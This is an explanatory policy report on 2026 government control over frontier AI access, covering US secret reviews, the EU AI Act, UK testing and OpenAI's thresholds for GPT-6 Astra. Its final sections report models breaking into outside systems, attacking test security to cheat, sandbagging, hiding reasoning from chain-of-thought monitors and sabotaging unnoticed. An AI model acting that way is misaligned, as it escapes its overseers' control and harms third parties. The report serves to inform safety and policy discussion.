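In July the government's role apparently grew from one launch to the developers' permanent lists of partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a CNBC report of 17 July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members itself, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, a similar programme.

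The decisions reportedly went through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) describes as a clearinghouse. If this is the clearinghouse in the order, it had taken on a new role, because the order had it coordinate work on software flaws, not choose customers. Officials could instead cite the order's line about selecting trusted partners in collaboration with developers, but that line describes working with a company rather than overruling it.

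The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This doesn't really contradict CNBC's sources, because a company can join a programme freely and then find that officials decide who gets its model. A developer that gave a partner access over the government's objection, and faced no consequences, would be much better evidence for the White House's position.

Having officials choose who gets access answers one complaint about Glasswing, that a private company was deciding for everybody, but there are still no criteria and no way to appeal. De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published what made them eligible.

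### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement. The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

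CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of the reviews or say whether a company took part. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". Most of the people who build the models have no security clearance, so they may not be able to read all the rules.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, and a coalition from the left and the right demanded the same. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In December the White House announced dates for a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal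 controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no change to the framework, though officials could have rewritten it without the public noticing.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues for tolerating the secrecy. It says the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It also says the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for attack as well as defence, and that any government would want to keep that private.

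This argument works better for the benchmark than for the rules around it. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and the answers might help attackers. But attackers would gain nothing useful from knowing about a deadline or a right of appeal. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has published thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number, but officials could still publish the kinds of ability they test for and what happens when the deadline passes.

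Semafor's argument also weakens the case for making a release wait for approval. If the review can't establish whether a model is safe, its result is a poor reason to hold the model back. Giving the government a head start requires a delay, but a fixed delay would be enough, and the developer could then release the model without approval.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

Adam Conner had already made the fullest argument that this is de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But officials now set the standards, decide who gets early access and decide when the public can have the model, and he thinks these powers together have the same effect as a licence. The June shutdown put a threat behind them. Conner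 argues that any company that got a request from the government after the shutdown had to consider what had happened to Anthropic.

Others had come to similar conclusions earlier. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) said within days of the shutdown that the administration had moved to create the same regime it had disclaimed in its order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes a complaint, based only on the order, that it was "teeing up the infrastructure" for licensing. Ropes & Gray wrote more cautiously that companies could come to feel they must comply with the reviews.

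Officials reply that the review is voluntary, and some facts support this. OpenAI was already showing them GPT-5.6 before they moved against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. The government allowed the model's release after 13 days. Axios' source also denied that the administration had suddenly become stricter, and said this was how it treated models of that calibre. But the same would be true under licensing, because a licensing authority also treats all products of a certain kind alike.

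The disagreement is about what would happen to a company that refused. Suppose a company must choose between a certain delay of 13 days, like OpenAI's, and the risk of an 18-day shutdown, like Anthropic's. If it counts only lost days of sales, it should accept the delay when it puts the chance of a shutdown above 13/18, or about 72%. But a shutdown also angers customers who have built products on the model, and the order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties. If the company considers these harms as bad as losing another 50 days of sales, it should accept the delay when the chance is above 13/68, or about 19%. Officials can therefore get a company to accept the delay without threatening it, as long as there is a moderate chance that they will repeat what they did in June, and the company can truthfully say that it volunteered.

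"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for consent that no law required. It is less clear whether the term also fits the framework since August, because the public does not know what happens under it to a company that declines to take part or ignores the result.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same to Anthropic. He is more worried about favouritism that nobody could detect. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. They could also hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. These cases are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders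 can't rule them out while the list of partners is secret.

### The advantage of being known to officials

Informal decisions favor companies with access to the officials who make them. Altman met with White House officials about GPT-5.6 in early June and discussed it with Commerce Secretary Lutnick two days before the preview. The head of a start-up with an equally capable model would probably have struggled to get either meeting.

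The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions nobody else. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the largest companies have read the finished framework, but most open-source developers have not. A company that knows the threshold can plan its launches around it, while a competitor that hasn't seen the framework has to guess.

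The same problem affects organisations that want to become trusted partners. Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for them and urged companies to approach the agencies "proactively". That was sensible advice, but published criteria would let a hospital or small security company apply without needing a law firm to find out whom to contact.

Some parts of the arrangement do not benefit large developers. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that officials planned to review only the top US models and exempt cheaper ones. Smaller developers may therefore never face a delay. OpenAI did face one and plainly disliked it. Early access is a clearer advantage for large companies, and the security vendors in Glasswing had it before their rivals.

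Just Security suspects that the leading developers may prefer official discretion, which they can influence, to a comprehensive law. OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits this. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should decide alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6, since a company that wants a predictable rule can resent an improvised one. But mandatory evaluations would also burden OpenAI less than they would a competitor with 30 employees.

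### What a compulsory review would need

Trump could not have made the review compulsory by executive order alone. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. This one cites the Constitution and federal law in general, without naming a statute. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

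De Mooy mentions one possible source of authority, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. Requiring permission to release a model would go much further than requiring reports, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old laws. Under its "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

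Even a new statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

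Lawyers disagree about whether releasing a model counts as speech. The argument that it does is strongest for open weights, because the developer publishes a file. In *Bernstein*, a 1999 encryption case, a US federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the author of source code to get a licence before publishing it online, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. However, programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. The argument is weaker for a hosted model such as GPT-5.6, because the government can say it is regulating a service that might break into computers. But most of the model's answers are ordinary text, and a ban on access blocks all of them.

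If releasing a model is speech, Congress could still require a licence, but only with strong safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, a censor must quickly either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the ban is justified. The court must then rule promptly. Later cases also require standards clear enough to keep officials from deciding as they please. The June order sets a time limit for only one stage and uses a classified threshold. It neither requires officials to justify a refusal nor provides for review by a judge. If Congress made that process compulsory without adding most of the missing safeguards, it would risk having the law struck down.

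A voluntary process can breach the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state called this advice, but the Supreme Court treated it as censorship because the distributors had good reason to obey. A developer could argue that it also had good reason to obey a request that came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models. Its case would be strongest if officials had demanded political changes to the model's answers in return for approval. Conner fears this but does not claim it has happened.

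To win a lawsuit, the developer would have to prove that officials had threatened it, since they are free to persuade it. It would also be suing the people whose goodwill it needs for its next model. OpenAI got its release in 13 days by cooperating, and a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer.

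## Who outside the United States gets access, and the EU's powers over release

By the summer of 2026, American officials had a say in who could use the most capable models. Banks, hospitals and public bodies in other countries run much of the same software as American ones, so a model that finds flaws in it puts them at risk too. The governments of those countries had no formal role in deciding who could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for those flaws first.

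### European banks without Mythos

About a week after Anthropic announced the model in April, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called the company a good example of a responsible one for holding the model back until people had thought about safeguards, according to Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic*. By May she was also complaining that giving access only to American companies put the rest of the world at a competitive disadvantage, according to Portfolio's *Készítik a pénzügyi rendszert a legrosszabbra* (2026). These views are consistent, because she can agree that the public shouldn't have a model and still object to the choice of who gets it.

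Officials at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, went further. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said that "all relevant institutions should have access" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 21 April 2026). On 29 April its chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to officially request access from "the company — or rather the United States" (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). Theurer said that without the model, banks could not test which flaws it would find.

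On 21 April, CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that the banks were expected to get access within days or weeks. More than a month later they still had none, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told them that their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and called them to a meeting. The ECB also supervises the European subsidiaries of Wall Street banks that had Mythos, and Elderson hoped they would share what they had learned with their competitors.

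### The White House objects

In late April, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the first 50. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials were concerned about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many more users without hampering the government's own use of the model. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, cite an official who confirmed the objection.

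A government that worries about computing power because it wants capacity kept free for itself is acting as a customer rather than taking a precaution. Unlike most customers, though, it can ask a supplier to turn others away. It is plausible that the objection kept European banks waiting, but this is unproven because nobody has published the list of 70.

On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 members to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number officials had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand, but did not say what had changed officials' minds. The new members were in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list that the *Financial Times* got from one unnamed source. The list includes seven EU countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain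 and Sweden), as well as Switzerland, Canada, India, Japan and others friendly to the United States. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so its announcement does not show whether they include any eurozone banks.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longer. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but they still had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). That reach was reasonable to negotiate, because a hosted model can only look for flaws in code that someone sends it. The US ban on foreign nationals then complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos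 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| European body | What it got | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos Preview, for testing | April 2026 |
| European Commission | A briefing on Mythos, but not the model | By mid-May |
| Unnamed organisations, reportedly in seven EU countries | Mythos Preview | From June, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
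| ENISA | Mythos 5, for testing | By 10 September |

### Exposure and the case for a small circle

European banks' exposure to attack is a stronger ground for complaint than Nagel's point about competition, since a bank gains little commercially from repairing its systems a few months before its rivals. If attackers get a model like Mythos, they may target a bank in Milan, yet neither the bank nor the Italian government had any say in who could prepare. The US government did have a say, and used it to argue for fewer members.

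Supporters of a small circle reply that it is safer for everyone, including people outside it, because access can leak through any member. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% with 50 members, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200.

This is a good argument for keeping the circle small, but not for choosing American members. Replacing one American member with an equally careful French bank would not change the risk of a leak. US officials can vet and prosecute American organisations more easily, but Anthropic had trusted a British government body with the model from the start. A public body can also act for many private ones. The ECB supervises about 111 banks, and a team there could have tested code that the banks sent in, adding only one member to the circle.

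China's case shows that exposure to software flaws can't by itself give a country a right to Mythos. Chinese hospitals are exposed to flaws in common software just as Italian banks are, and Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes private fear of the model there. At a meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic to give Beijing access, and the company refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* says that the request was not an official demand, although such conversations often prepare the way for diplomacy, and that it alarmed the White House's National Security Council.

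Being at risk is a good reason to receive warnings and prompt repairs, and to have a say in the rules. It is not enough to justify access to Mythos itself, because a government that planned to attack others with the model could also truthfully point to its own vulnerable hospitals. An organisation should also have to show that it will use the model for defence and can keep it secure. Many European banks could probably have met that test.

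### A European alternative

After the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depending on American models looked risky even to organisations that had access to them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the danger of relying on a few models and compared it to the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*). Some Europeans had already called for an independent European version of Mythos.

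The obvious company to build one is Mistral, a French developer that has trained its own models since 2023. It was therefore independent before Mythos, but the shutdown gave European customers a new reason to want that independence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is critical of his American rivals' warnings. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his argument that the debate over AI safety obscures failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems. Mensch gains customers if people believe him, but there was some evidence for his argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted by then that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

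A European model would help defenders only if it came close to Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. It would reduce the threat of an order from Washington but not remove it, because Mistral trains on American-designed chips, which the US government can also control. If Mistral built such a model, it would have to decide who gets access, as Anthropic does. A bank that Mistral turned down would be no better defended than one that Anthropic turned down, though it could complain to a regulator with legal powers over Mistral.

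### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's powers over release come from the AI Act, a 2024 law whose chapter on general-purpose models applies to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their harmful effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

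Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold to the group.

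Developers can count training operations in advance, whereas the US benchmark for covered models is classified. But the count measures the computing used to train a model, not how well the model can hack. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a more dangerous model that stays below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it.

Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for developers of all general-purpose models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists the risks that developers must address, including chemical, biological and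 nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control.

Under these rules, the developer assesses its own model and can release it without a licence or other approval from the Commission. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Mythos was not yet on the market then, so this grace period does not cover it.

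### The Commission's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by mid-October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information from the developer | First requests on 29 August |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, through an API or deeper technical access, when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
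| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. The 7% of turnover that news reports sometimes mention applies to banned uses of AI, not to these duties. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information requested under Article 91 or refuses access for an evaluation under Article 92.

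Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the August requests came in two sets. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Several news outlets merged the two sets and reported that the Commission was questioning 30 companies about safety.

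In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Such requests come before formal proceedings and do not mean that a company has broken the law, though some headlines called this an investigation. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until these are ready, it will struggle to use Article 92 without outside help.

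The US government's order to Anthropic in June took effect at once and gave no reasons. The EU procedure would have treated the company differently. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Before using Article 93, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. It can demand safety measures based on an evaluation only if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

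The drawback is that the Commission may act too slowly. A jailbreak can spread in hours, and nobody knows how fast the Commission could withdraw a model, because it has never tried. Political pressure from the United States may also slow it down. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs. Officials who wanted to take a leading American model off the market would have to expect a similar threat.

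### No duty to offer a model

The Act can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot make a developer offer one there. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Supplying Mythos Preview to Glasswing's EU members may therefore have brought it under the Act, even though the public could not buy it. The Act does not cover a model supplied only to American organisations.

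Article 92 comes closest to a right of access, since it lets the Commission force a developer to open a model to the Commission's evaluators. The evaluators may use that access only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and the article gives no access to a bank that wants to scan its own code with the model. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 more than five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a legal demand.

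EU competition law can occasionally force a dominant company to supply others. The courts allow this only when the product is indispensable and the company has no good reason to refuse. Anthropic has competitors with similar models and could cite security as its reason to refuse. If the US government ordered the refusal, Anthropic could not obey a European order to supply without breaking American law.

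Virkkunen told reporters that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. This rule would be sensible for a general release. If she also applied it to Glasswing, European hospitals and water utilities would lose access to Mythos while American ones kept it, and attackers would be no worse off.

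The Act's reach before release is also in dispute. *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026) claims that the Commission can demand a model for inspection before it goes on sale. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

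Even that may go too far. Article 2 exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The companies would have a good argument in court, and if they won, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model until somebody offered it for sale in Europe.

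### Britain tests by agreement

The UK's AISI has no comparable powers. Developers give it models under voluntary agreements and can legally refuse. It can report alarming findings to the developer and the government, but it cannot block or delay a release. Even so, it had access to Mythos Preview in April, about five months before ENISA got any version of the model. It had built expertise and working relationships since 2023, and in the spring these helped more in getting access than the EU's legal powers, which had not yet taken effect.

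The arrangement looked weaker in early September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Parliament from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that Anthropic had said "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

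Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report is probably right, since a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and a senior US official defended the request to Politico. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the US official as saying the developers are "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

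The request is a less certain explanation for the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint infers that Anthropic was following the request, but the company said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The policy also does not seem to have kept AISI away from every new model, because the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. US authorities may have finished with Astra first.

The US official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This gives the United States the same kind of head start that Glasswing gave its members. Delaying partners' access also has a drawback for Americans, because a second team of testers can find flaws the first one missed, as AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests.

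On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a US reversal, though the account comes from the British side. Narayan said the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship, but he did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

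## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a company applies its own thresholds

Some developers had written their own rules for dangerous models well before governments began to intervene. These rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, written in advance, that trigger stricter requirements for a model. OpenAI had no such threshold for GPT-2, so nobody could say what result would have kept the model private for good. With a threshold, a company commits itself before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can later compare its conduct with its promise. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared for the first time that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level in its rules, and it began to release the model two days later.

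### High and Critical

OpenAI published the first version of its rules in December 2023 and took the definitions it applied to Astra from the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

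Each kind of ability has two levels, High and Critical. For hacking, the levels depend partly on zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Cyber level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong protection against theft of the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale use inside the company |
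| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for this level |

A model rated High makes existing kinds of attack easier to carry out and more common, while one rated Critical could create a new kind of danger.

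OpenAI runs automated tests before each major release and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for a deeper study. It judges the model's ability first and then whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can do so without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may consult outside experts and testers, but they have no vote.

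The framework never prohibited the release of a Critical model, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), published before any model had reached Critical, described it as a level at which models are unsafe. OpenAI may release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it does not state how much risk may remain. The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair because defining danger precisely does little to constrain a company that can decide later what counts as safe enough.

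### From warning to designation

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. In doing so, it followed its framework, which tells it to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

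OpenAI's restraint delayed its training and required extra computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August. Monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

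Besides the threshold, OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down, which was that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The company might therefore have paused the training even if Astra had been bad at hacking.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the evidence for the Critical designation on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

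OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protective layer and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control.

These results come close to meeting the definition of Critical but do not clearly meet every part of it. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems without human help, whereas OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in a study led by experts. A company determined to avoid the label could have used that gap to argue for High. OpenAI chose the stricter level, which counts in its favour, though the label had little consequence for the company by then, because OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough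 for release.

OpenAI therefore never had a model that it had publicly designated Critical but could not yet approve, so the rule about halting development was never clearly tested. Some Astra training had continued in August under the new controls, but OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had not yet designated the model Critical and was already tightening security.

The missing standard for Critical models is more awkward for OpenAI. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That version's examples of safeguards are for High models, and none sets out what a Critical model must pass. On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition. It described the necessary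 safeguards in the same post in which it declared them sufficient, so outsiders could not read the standard before OpenAI announced that Astra had met it.

### A public version that refuses

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the September announcement gives only the score. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also screens requests and answers with classifiers and can ban accounts, so the true chance should be lower, and the refusal rate alone can't show how safe the whole system is.

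OpenAI divided access by capability, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme.

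OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API would stop.

OpenAI also divided access by price. Some cybersecurity customers got Astra on 3 September and other paying customers soon afterwards, but people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan did not, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This part of the restriction is easier to explain by a shortage of computing power or a wish to sell better subscriptions than as a precaution, since paying for a more expensive plan doesn't show that a customer has good intentions. The safety and commercial motives overlap a little, because the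 monitoring makes every task that Astra performs with tools more expensive to serve.

### When the user is not the danger

*Path to Astra* distinguishes two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack something, or it could take harmful actions nobody asked for. AI developers call a model misaligned when it acts against what people intended.

A trusted access programme protects only against malicious users. The 2025 framework lists trust-based access among its safeguards against malicious users but not among those against a misaligned model. Suppose a hospital asks Astra to look for flaws in its network, and the model breaks into a supplier's computers because that is the quickest way to finish. OpenAI could not have prevented this by checking every member of the hospital's staff.

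Suppose 200 vetted organisations each give a model 10,000 tasks a year, and the model exceeds its authority once in 100,000 tasks. This would happen about 20 times a year, however honest the customers are. Halving the number of customers would halve the number of incidents, but choosing more trustworthy ones would help only if they also supervised the model better. Because vetted customers get the version with fewer restrictions on hacking, each incident could do more damage.

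For this second danger, OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well, with automatic monitoring as a backup. To test the training, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, reports 48% for Sol in what seems to be a similar test. The difference doesn't affect the comparison much, but it suggests the figures depend on how OpenAI sets up or counts the tests.

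If a model behaves well in all of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, and with 2 million tasks a year even a far smaller rate would matter. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that, in simulations, the UK's AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers.

The monitors that OpenAI used as a backup had also become less reliable. They read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on release day that Astra could control these notes better than Sol and was less likely to put anything incriminating in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

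OpenAI pointed out that Astra did this mostly under instruction, and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Astra is also better than Sol at hiding misbehaviour, however, the monitors may have missed more of it, and the real improvement may be smaller.

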